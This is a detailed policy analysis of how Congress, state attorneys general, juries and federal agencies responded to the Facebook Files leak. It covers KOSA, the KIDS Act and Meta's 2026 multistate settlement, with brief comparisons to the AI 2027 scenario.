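Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced KOSA in February 2022, five months after the first article. Its central provision is a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. Platforms would have to give young users protective settings and turn on the strongest ones by default. The version that reached the Senate floor in 2024 also required annual independent audits and gave researchers access to data, which Blumenthal said would stop companies from hiding harm. These requirements responded to the charge that Facebook had withheld its research.

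On the day of the vote, Blackburn credited whistleblowers from the companies with showing that platforms knew they were causing harm. Blumenthal said that he and Blackburn had shared the goal for "3-plus years", so their work began before the leak. The two senators were already looking for evidence when Haugen brought it to them. They also gave a great deal of credit to bereaved parents, some of whom watched from the gallery.

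The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA in 2022 and again in 2023. The full Senate passed it in a package with COPPA 2.0 on 30 July 2024, nearly three years after the first Facebook Files article. The vote was 91 to 3 (Brooks Pierce, *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum*), with Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden voting no.

Blumenthal predicted that the House would pass the bill quickly and that it would become law that autumn. Blackburn told the Senate that House leaders supported it. In September a House committee approved a version with a weaker duty of care, but the full House never voted on it. Elon Musk endorsed KOSA in the last weeks of the year, shortly before he joined the Trump administration. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that he agreed with the bill's purpose but worried about its effect on free speech. The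 bill died when the Congress ended in January 2025.

### Two rival bills in 2026

The Senate sponsors reintroduced their bill on 14 May 2025, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 1748 (119th) Congressional Activities*. House Republicans put their own version into a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The package has the same initials as an older bill that senators cited in 2021. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on a party-line vote on 5 March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026) reported.

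In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a compromise that added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stricter laws. On 29 June the House passed the bill by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders used suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill passed with 11 votes to spare. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that 85 Democrats and 32 Republicans voted no.

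The KIDS Act also includes a version of COPPA 2.0. The Senate has passed its own version, with different wording, so the two chambers still have to agree on one text.

The larger dispute is over KOSA. *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains how the bill's two versions differ.

| | Senate bill (KOSA) | Kids Online Safety section of the House's KIDS Act |
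|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Use reasonable care in creating any design feature, to prevent and mitigate listed harms | Keep and enforce reasonable policies and procedures that address listed harms |
| Harms | All those in the House bill, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and diagnosable depression and anxiety related to compulsive use | Severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling, and financial harm from deception |
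| Services | Includes online games, messaging apps and video streaming | Mainly platforms for sharing users' posts |
| When a platform "knows" a user is a minor | When it has actual knowledge, or when the circumstances fairly imply it | When it knew or should have known |
| Deadline for answering reports of harm | 10 days, or 21 for platforms with fewer than 10 million monthly users | 10 days |
| Direct messages | No explicit requirement | Controls for parents and teenagers |

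The Instagram research in the leak was about body image, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, none of which is on the House bill's list of harms. The bill does include safeguards relevant to them, such as limits on features that encourage compulsive use and a way to opt out of personalised recommendations. But it would not make a company responsible for the kind of harm Haugen testified about in the Senate.

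Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, rejected the KIDS Act the day the House passed it, calling it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026).

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that nobody opposed the bill and that Blackburn claimed 75 of the 100 senators as co-sponsors.

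On 30 September, exactly five years after Davis testified, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Paul objected, and senators left Washington until after the midterm elections.

On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Senate bill. According to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*, one reason was that the large settlement Meta agreed with the states in August does not bind other companies. The attorneys general also wanted a standard that could adapt as technology changes, and they mentioned children's growing use of AI products.

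By 30 November the full Senate had still not voted on KOSA, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). Blumenthal hopes to attach it to another bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If that fails, the sponsors must reintroduce KOSA and take it back through committee.

### The free-speech objection

Paul argues that a duty of care would lead platforms to suppress speech that the First Amendment protects. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), have made similar arguments for years. Ibrahim (2026) defends Paul in *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason.

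A company that could be sued over harm to a minor doesn't know in advance which post will harm which teenager. It faces a penalty if it leaves up a post that a regulator later blames for an eating disorder, but loses almost nothing by removing a harmless one, so its lawyers' advice will lead it to remove too much.

Blumenthal answers that KOSA regulates products, not speech. He compares it to the rules that required seatbelts and airbags in cars, and the bill applies the duty to "any design feature". The argument works well for some features, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications at midnight. These operate the same way whatever a post says, and a company could switch them off for minors without reading any posts.

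The distinction between design and content is much weaker for recommendation algorithms, because an algorithm's harm depends on what it recommends. Facebook's own research linked fashion and celebrity posts to more negative comparison. A company acting on this finding would show teenage girls fewer pictures of models, which are lawful and which many girls want to see. Hiding like counts avoids this problem, but it achieved little in Project Daisy.

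So the critics are right that the duty of care would reach some lawful speech, though it is harder to say how much. The Senate sponsors have narrowed the bill, and depression and anxiety now count only if the symptoms are objectively verifiable, clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use. A distressing news article would probably not meet that test. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, told the Senate in 2024 that the original bill could have permitted political censorship and that he became a co-sponsor after the changes.

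None of this has persuaded Paul. His July 2024 speech, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), began almost word for word like the one he gave in September 2026.

Courts might well uphold part of the law and strike down the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), judges apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, to restrictions based on the content of speech. They apply an easier test to content-neutral restrictions, and some courts have found that certain limits on design features do not restrict speech at all. On that reasoning, a rule against autoplay is more likely to survive than a rule about which posts platforms must recommend.

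The House responded by dropping the duty of care from its bill. This lost the support of the Senate sponsors and did not satisfy the civil liberties groups. The ACLU opposes both bills. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Roll Call that the House bill would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet".

### LGBTQ and abortion content

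A narrower version of the objection is that the law would be enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, whose leaders are chosen by the president. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told supporters in August 2026 that KOSA and the bills beside it would let President Trump's FTC remove abortion, sex education and LGBTQ resources from the internet. Markey voted to send KOSA to the full Senate but said afterwards that he still feared it would be used against LGBTQ young people.

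The bill's text makes a direct attack of this kind difficult. Its list of harms does not mention sexuality or abortion, and the FTC would have to tie a design feature to one of the listed harms. To claim that a support forum for gay teenagers caused anxiety, the agency would have to show clinically diagnosable symptoms and a link to compulsive use, and defend the claim in court.

But an agency can frighten a company without winning a case. To avoid an investigation, a platform might stop recommending such material to minors, and nobody outside the company would see the decision. This fear is reasonable, and narrower definitions only partly address it. It applies whichever party holds the White House, which helps explain why both Paul and Markey have doubts about the bill.

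### Age checks

Both bills state that they do not require platforms to verify anyone's age. The EFF argues that they would lead to age verification anyway, because a platform with special obligations towards minors has to find out which users are minors. Joe Mullin, an EFF analyst quoted by Roll Call, expects companies to rely on driving licences, passports and facial scans. Adults would have to identify themselves too. The ACLU adds that some adults have no valid identification and that others would avoid sensitive material for fear of a data breach.

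The Congressional Research Service thinks that some companies would probably check ages but that others might apply the protections to everybody. Protecting everybody avoids the privacy problem and is technically simple, but it could cost a company a lot of advertising revenue if adults spent less time on a service without autoplay or personalised recommendations. Companies would therefore be tempted to check ages, and the EFF's prediction seems more likely for the largest platforms.

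On this point the House bill is at least as strict as the Senate's. Its "should have known" standard would expose a platform to liability if it failed to notice what a reasonably careful company would have noticed. The House package also requires pornography sites to verify age, and the Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law of this type. The Senate bill orders a study of whether phones or operating systems could confirm a user's age, which might spare people from sending documents to every site.

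### State laws and the bargain over AI

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Technology companies generally prefer one national rule to fifty, while the Senate sponsors want states to remain free to pass stronger laws. "Preemption should not be a part of it, period," Blumenthal said in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Pallone replied that the compromise expressly lets states do so, including by passing laws with a duty of care.

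The text of the House bill seems to support Pallone's side of this argument. The bill would override a state law only where the two conflict, and it preserves state laws that give minors greater protection as well as ordinary lawsuits over defective products. But courts have sometimes read "conflict" broadly, to cover state laws that interfere with Congress's goals, so some risk to state laws remains.

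Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, warned at a briefing that the House bill would help companies defending lawsuits to argue that they have no duty to design safe products. A weak federal standard might do this even if it overrode no state law, because a company could cite its compliance as evidence to a jury that it had been careful.

In 2026 the dispute became part of a larger one over AI, as the Trump administration wanted Congress to override some state AI laws. According to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), the White House and Blackburn discussed a trade in which the White House would support KOSA and Blackburn would accept some pre-emption of state AI laws. Child-safety groups disliked the idea, and White House officials disagreed with each other about how far pre-emption should go. By November no such deal had produced a vote.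 After four years, a bill that began with leaked research on Instagram had become a bargaining chip in a dispute over state AI laws, as can easily happen when a bill is delayed that long.

### Who decides what gets a vote

KOSA has enough support to pass the Senate, because it has 75 co-sponsors and ending debate takes only 60 votes. Paul's objection blocked only an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, could have scheduled an ordinary vote, as the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had done in 2024. That would have taken several days, because a determined opponent can insist on every procedural stage. The House would still have had to pass the bill.

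Thune's reasons for not doing so are unclear. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photograph of Zuckerberg in the Capitol on 26 March 2026 after a meeting in Thune's office. Nothing public indicates what they discussed, and chief executives visit majority leaders for many reasons.

The House has been the larger obstacle. Its leaders never put KOSA to a vote in 2024. They held a vote in 2026, but on a text that the Senate sponsors had already rejected. Members who voted for it could tell parents that they had acted, but the two chambers still disagreed. Sarah Philips of Fight for the Future similarly accused members of the Senate committee of advancing bills they knew would fail so that they could campaign on them.

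In January 2027 Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This may help the Senate version less than Blumenthal expects. Pallone, who negotiated the House compromise, is in line to chair the committee that handles the bill, and the House Democrats who voted in June were split. Blumenthal also loses his Republican partner, because Blackburn is leaving the Senate to become governor of Tennessee.

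### What lobbying can explain

At Haugen's hearing, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, blamed technology lobbyists for blocking privacy legislation. Five years later, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that House Republicans had weakened the KIDS Act under pressure from big technology companies, according to *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026).

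Meta reported spending about $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021 and about $24 million in 2024, the year in which KOSA passed the Senate and failed in the House. These totals cover everything Meta lobbies on, including taxes, trade and AI, so they don't show how much went toward KOSA. Meta's disclosure filings also don't show what its lobbyists said or whether the lobbying changed any votes.

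The companies were not united either. Musk, who owns the social network X, supported KOSA in 2024, and OpenAI endorsed it in 2026, according to a release from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal. The June compromise in the House moved towards stronger state laws and more privacy protection, which suggests the companies were not dictating the text.

Lobbying probably mattered most where nobody had to vote in public. Persuading one leader not to schedule a bill is easier than persuading 41 senators to vote against a bill to protect children. But the ACLU and the EFF would have opposed KOSA without any help from Meta, and their arguments gave any leader who wanted to delay a respectable reason to do so. The public evidence can't separate the influence of lobbying money from that of the arguments.

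### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress passed one notable online-safety law in these years. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024. The Senate passed it in February 2025 by unanimous consent, the procedure Paul later used to stop KOSA. The House approved it in April by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, eleven months after its introduction. According to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026), the law became fully enforceable in the first half of 2026, and Congress enacted no new law on minors online that year.

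The leak seems to have contributed little to this law. Its sponsors don't appear to have relied on Haugen's documents, and the text doesn't appear to address anything in them. Facebook's Instagram research had nothing to do with fake nude pictures. Cruz built his case on Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl. In October 2023 a classmate used an AI app to make nude images of her and posted them on Snapchat, and her family spent months trying to get them removed. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and Meta supported it.

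The Facebook Files may have contributed indirectly. Klobuchar had taken part in Haugen's hearing, and years of testimony about harm to children may have made other members more willing to vote for any bill on the subject. That would be very hard to prove, and Berry's case seems a sufficient explanation on its own.

The contrast with KOSA also helps test the free-speech explanation. Civil liberties groups objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act too, but Congress passed it. The groups warned that people would file false requests to remove lawful material and that platforms would comply without checking. Trump gave this concern some support when he told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself.

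The Take It Down Act addressed a much narrower problem. Most states already punished people for sharing intimate images without consent, so few members of Congress wanted to defend the images. A company can more easily tell whether it removed a picture within 48 hours than whether it has taken reasonable care to prevent depression. The images also had identifiable victims whose injuries nobody disputed, whereas Facebook could dispute what its surveys meant.

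The only child-safety measure with a clear route through Congress in December 2026 is also narrow. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators have added a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The Hawley-Durbin bill would make it easier for victims of child sexual abuse to sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Even narrow bills can stall. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over intimate images made with AI, but by mid-November the House had not taken it up.

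## How attorneys general, federal agencies and juries used existing law

While Congress argued over new bills, state attorneys general sued Meta under existing laws. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer and can sue a company for deceiving the state's consumers. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay most of the states up to $17.1 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

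This was the third step on the scale of government responses, the use of existing powers, and it came four years and eleven months after the Wall Street Journal's first article. Federal agencies achieved much less, although Haugen's lawyers had given her documents directly to one of them.

### From investigation to trial

A bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram on 18 November 2021, about nine weeks after the first article. California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont led it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general had already written to Zuckerberg asking him to drop his plan for a children's version of the app.

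The public saw little of the investigation for nearly two years. Attorneys general can demand documents from a company before they sue, and these states did so. On 24 October 2023 a coalition filed its complaint in the federal court for northern California, and nine other attorneys general sued in their own states' courts. The federal case joined a multidistrict litigation, which puts related lawsuits from around the country before one judge, in this case Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She was already handling hundreds of private suits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

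In the summer of 2026, Meta lost its last two attempts to avoid a trial. On 30 June, Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case in the company's favour without a trial, according to *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. On 10 August, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and declined to postpone the trial.

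The trial opened on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the case for 29 states. It was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have departed from its findings. Lawyers expected the trial to last about six weeks and Zuckerberg to testify.

The trial probably influenced when Meta settled more than whether it did. Two Meta executives signed the settlement on 25 August, the day Mosseri took the stand. But the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), and the prospect of Zuckerberg testifying had existed all along.

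### How the claims got past Section 230

Section 230 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted. A lawsuit can go ahead if its claims don't depend on that treatment. The states sued over deceptive statements, children's data and app design, and these three kinds of claim had very different chances of surviving.

The deception claims were the safest. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and Meta, not its users, had made the statements in question, such as assurances about how safe Instagram was for teenagers. The states had to prove only that the company had misled the public, not that Instagram had made a particular child ill. This suited Facebook's leaked surveys, which were weak evidence on whether Instagram caused harm but much stronger evidence of what the company knew.

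The data claims came under COPPA, which state attorneys general can enforce as well as the federal government. Meta bans children under 13, but the states argued that it knew many had signed up with false birth dates and that it collected their data without a parent's permission. Section 230 was of little use to Meta here either, because these claims concerned collecting data rather than publishing.

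The design claims were the hardest. The states and the private plaintiffs relied on an argument that a federal appeals court had accepted in *Lemmon v. Snap* in May 2021, four months before the Facebook Files. Three young men had died in a speeding car, and their parents blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court allowed the suit to proceed because a company's duty to make a reasonably safe product is separate from a publisher's duty over content.

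Gonzalez Rogers applied this idea feature by feature. In November 2023, she allowed claims in the private lawsuits over weak parental controls, poor age checks, filters that alter a user's appearance and accounts that were needlessly hard to delete. She ruled that Section 230 blocked claims over endless feeds, algorithms that promote compulsive use, and the lack of default time limits or night-time blocks. In October 2024, she took much the same approach to the states' claims of unfair design and let most of their deception claims proceed.

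The states had a strong case about Meta's statements but a narrower one about the design of its products. The settlement still gives them a default time limit and a night-time block, which were among the features the judge had ruled out as grounds for a design claim. The states might have won these as a remedy for deception, but because Meta agreed to them, they didn't have to try. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, said in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) that some of the changes would also have been hard to get through legislation. A statute capping teenagers' time on social media would face an immediate First Amendment challenge, whereas Meta has given up its right to object.

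The deception theory would also work against an AI company. In AI 2027, if OpenBrain's leaders had told the public their models were safe after they received the safety team's memo, a state could use the memo as evidence that they knew otherwise. But if the case took as long as Meta's, the state would get its settlement long after the committee had voted on Agent-4.

### What Meta agreed to

The settlement is in force. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved it a few hours after the two sides filed it. *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she first held a hearing, where she questioned lawyers about the details and raised concerns about Meta's use of attorney-client privilege. Some reports describe the deal as awaiting court approval, as does the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement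 with Meta* (2026), which the office issued earlier that day. The consent judgment is a court order, so the states can go back to the judge if Meta breaks it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The most detailed account of the terms is by PPC Land (2026), a trade site that covers digital advertising.

| Subject | What Meta must do for teenagers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Cut off access after two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent allows more | Within about six months, then for five years |
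| Nights | Block access from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the block, and silence most notifications from 10pm to 7am | Within about six months, and the access block then runs for five years |
| School | Silence most notifications from 8am to 3pm on weekdays between mid-August and mid-June | Within about six months |
| Pauses | Interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break | By late December 2026 |
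| Feed | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the user follows, which parents can make compulsory | By late December 2026 |
| Comparison | Hide the number of likes unless a parent agrees to show it, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Within about six months |
| Age | Estimate the age of every user in the participating states and test the methods each year | Within one year |

The obligations on time limits and nighttime use last five years but can be extended to ten, and most of the others last ten. As of 4 December 2026, none of the deadlines for the product changes in the table had passed, so it was too early to know how well the changes work.

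The daily limit doesn't count time spent on messages or on videos of 22 minutes or longer. But Meta may not suggest either to a teenager who has reached the limit, and it must add up time across all the accounts it can link to the same person.

These protections also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. If it uses a commercial age-checking method, it is allowed to wrongly classify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of younger teenagers as adults. For methods it develops itself, the limits are 14% and 7% in the first year, and 10% and 5% in the second. Anyone whose age Meta has not assessed within 14 days of joining gets the teenage settings.

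The company's own records contain some evidence that the settlement's rule on likes will do little for teenagers. In Project Daisy, hiding like counts left users' general well-being unchanged.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), Meta and a committee of states choose the auditor together, and the auditor publishes summaries and reviews Meta's plans for fixing serious failures. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

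Another clause bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) points out that the attorneys general can now act on a false safety claim without proving a new violation of consumer law. This clause may fit the original scandal better than any other part of the settlement, because the best-supported charge in Haugen's disclosure was that the company had kept its research from people who asked for it.

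These measures do not quite reach step five, control over the company's decisions. Officials have no vote on what Meta launches next and no general power to veto it, but Meta must operate within the rules they wrote into a court order. An auditor who has access to internal data and can communicate with the attorneys general still provides more supervision than any federal agency obtained after the leak.

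### The conditions about rivals

Meta's lawyers also got a concession in the deal, which makes the stricter terms depend on what its rivals do. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits, by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an independent audit, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and two hours in total, and its night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am. Meta then also owes the states more money, provided its most profitable rivals make comparable payments.

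Meta has a commercial reason to want its rivals to agree to limits too, even though it would then have to pay the states about $5 billion more. A teenager who reaches the Instagram limit can open TikTok, so a limit on Meta alone sends users to its competitors. The money gives the states a strong incentive to pursue TikTok and YouTube. Those companies gain little by volunteering, and if they never agree, Meta keeps the money.

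Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, argues in Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* that only Congress can make such protections permanent and apply them to every platform. She is right about the deal's limits, because a consent judgment binds only the company that signed it, and this one states that it sets no precedent outside the participating states.

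Florida refused to join and said it would go to trial. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts compared to the profound harms".

### Why the reported totals differ

Newspapers and officials gave totals for the settlement ranging from $12.1 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land calculated the following sums from the settlement's exhibits.

| Payment | Guaranteed | Only if rivals join |
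|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to 47 states, Washington DC and three territories | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| Older state claims over Cambridge Analytica | $0.46 billion | none |
| The states' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion | none |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

These states can therefore receive at most about $17.2 billion. Excluding legal costs, the guaranteed amount is $12.1 billion and the maximum is $17.1 billion, which match the figures New Jersey's attorney general announced.

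Meta put the total at about $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional. Most of the difference from the $17.2 billion figure is probably due to Texas, which negotiated separately and will get $1 billion. According to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026), Meta said that its total includes the Texas deal. Adding the $1 billion to $17.2 billion gives $18.2 billion, which is consistent with Meta's approximate total. The separate deal is also why some reports count 47 states and others 48.

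The Texas terms are similar. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports a two-hour daily limit, stricter age checks and notifications turned off during school hours.

The guaranteed payments to the 47 states, including the Cambridge Analytica money and the legal costs, are spread over years and have a present value of about $10 billion at an interest rate of 5%. Meta expected to record a legal expense of roughly that size in the third quarter of 2026. Its net profit in the quarter before the settlement was around $16 billion, more than enough to cover that amount. Engstrom told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow", and Meta's shares rose by about 1% on the day.

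The product rules could matter more to Meta than the payments because they reduce the time teenagers spend looking at advertisements, though nobody outside the company can yet say by how much.

### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

Two juries ruled against Meta within days of each other in March 2026. The cases were of different kinds, and they show how much a plaintiff's burden of proof depends on the law behind the claim.

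In Los Angeles, a young woman identified in court as KGM sued Meta and YouTube for negligence, saying that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. Meta's share was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

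KGM had to prove that the apps had contributed to one person's illness, which the attorneys general could largely avoid. Her lawyers could use her medical history, her record of using the apps and expert witnesses, none of which Facebook's anonymous surveys could supply. The verdict does not settle the scientific dispute about teenagers in general, because a jury decides whether harm to one person was more likely than not. The case was also a bellwether for many similar ones, and a thousand awards of the same size would cost the companies $6 billion.

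New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in state court in December 2023, separately from the multistate coalition. His investigators had opened accounts posing as children, which received sexual material and approaches from adults. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were. A jury imposed a $375 million penalty under New Mexico's consumer protection law. The law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the penalty implies at least 75,000 violations.

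In a second phase, a judge considered the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct harming a whole community. He awarded another $567 million to repair the damage and ordered changes, including restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. That is about three hours a day, so the multistate settlement's two-hour daily limit appears stricter, though the two limits may not count time in the same way.

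Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and both Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, contested the one in Los Angeles. Appeals courts could reduce or overturn either award, and Section 230 is an obvious ground for appeal. By settling, the states avoided this risk and will get their money without years of appeals, but they gave up the chance of a larger judgment. Meta claimed in a court filing that such a judgment could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely or even impossible.

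The multistate deal leaves other plaintiffs free to continue, including the roughly 1,200 school districts and many families that still have cases against social media companies. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represents some of these families, called the settlement a "watershed moment" but promised to keep fighting for parents whose children had died and for young people who were still ill.

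### The SEC, the shareholders and the FTC

Haugen's lawyers first went to the SEC, with complaints that Facebook had misled investors. The agency usually keeps its investigations secret, and no case against Meta over these complaints has become public. Federal law generally gives the agency five years to seek a civil penalty. For statements Facebook made before December 2021, that time has run out unless the company agreed to extend it.

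The weakness of the complaints was probably materiality, the requirement that a statement be important to a reasonable investor. The company's shares hardly moved on the day the Instagram article appeared, so an agency lawyer would have found it hard to argue that investors cared a great deal about the research. The later falls in the share price gave that argument some support.

Shareholders also sued on the same theory. In November 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, filed a suit for the state's public employee pension fund. He claimed that Facebook had inflated its share price by misleading investors between April and October 2021, and that they had lost more than $100 billion when the truth came out. It is hard to show that the leak caused the loss, because Apple's privacy changes and a falling market hit the shares in the same weeks. The multistate settlement specifically leaves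 shareholder claims open.

The FTC already had an order against Facebook, imposed with the 2019 penalty for privacy violations. In May 2023 it proposed tightening that order. The changes would have barred Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until an independent assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied.

This second condition would have come closer to step five than anything else a public body proposed after the leak, because it would have let an outsider hold up every product launch. But the FTC's reasons had little to do with Haugen. It relied on the assessor's findings of gaps in the privacy programme and on allegations that Facebook had misled parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. One of the three commissioners who voted for the proposal, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether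 the agency had authority to add rules on minors' data to an order about something else.

Meta called the proposal a political stunt and went to court, but judges refused in November 2023 and again in March 2024 to stop the FTC from proceeding. The agency still had not finalized the changes two years after proposing them, and it does not appear to have done so since. Its other large case against Meta, an antitrust suit that began before the leak, failed at trial in November 2025.

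Existing powers can be slow to use. The FTC had an order, an assessor and a willing majority of commissioners, but litigation over whether it could use its powers still delayed it. In AI 2027, the White House avoids this delay because OpenBrain agrees to the amended contract.

### How much rested on Haugen's documents

The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times traces the states' lawsuit to an investigation that followed the Journal's articles. The timing supports this, since the investigation came nine weeks after the articles, which is quick for a coalition of that size. But the attorneys general had written to Zuckerberg about Instagram four months before the leak, so some of them might have investigated anyway.

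The gap between the company's research and its public statements gave the states the outline of a deception claim. Investigators also learned from the documents what to ask for. Facebook gave a vague answer when two senators made a vague request for its research, but it is much harder for a company to do that when a lawyer requests a specific study by name and date.

By the time of the trial, the strongest evidence had come from sources other than Haugen's leak. For example, Mosseri had publicly promoted "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close Instagram. According to The National Law Review, an internal document at the trial showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. Instagram introduced the feature in December 2021, seven months after Haugen left, so the states could only have got this figure from Meta or from someone who worked there later.

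Arturo Béjar was the other important source. He worked on safety as an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021. He testified in Oakland that internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted. He had emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about these findings on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen appeared before the Senate, and he told his story publicly two years later. Facebook's spokesman had attacked Haugen for never having worked on child safety, but Béjar had worked on it and could describe first-hand what she had only read about.

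Private lawsuits also helped. Bergman has said he founded his law centre in 2021 after reading Haugen's testimony and the *Lemmon v. Snap* decision. That is good evidence that the leak brought in lawyers, though he needed the court decision too. The private cases reached Gonzalez Rogers a year before the states' complaint, and her rulings in them settled many of the Section 230 questions the states would face. Five months before the settlement, the Los Angeles verdict showed Meta that a jury could find against it on the much harder question of causation.

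| Action | Link to Haugen's documents | Other evidence or cause | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC complaints | Direct, since they consisted of the documents | None known | No public case |
| Ohio pension fund's suit | Direct | Movements in the share price | Not covered by the states' settlement |
| Multistate case | Strong at the start, weaker by the trial | Discovery, Béjar, Mosseri's testimony | Up to $17.1 billion and product changes |
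| Los Angeles case | Indirect | The plaintiff's own history, experts, discovery | $6 million, contested |
| New Mexico case | Weak | Decoy accounts | $942 million and product changes, Meta to appeal |
| FTC's proposed order | None apparent | The privacy assessor's findings | Apparently never final |

The SEC complaints relied most heavily on the leaked documents and had no visible result. The cases that won money relied on evidence that the plaintiffs gathered after the leak, using legal powers that journalists and whistleblowers do not have. Discovery, in particular, gave them sworn testimony and complete files, so Facebook could not object that the evidence was "curated", as it had with Haugen's selection.

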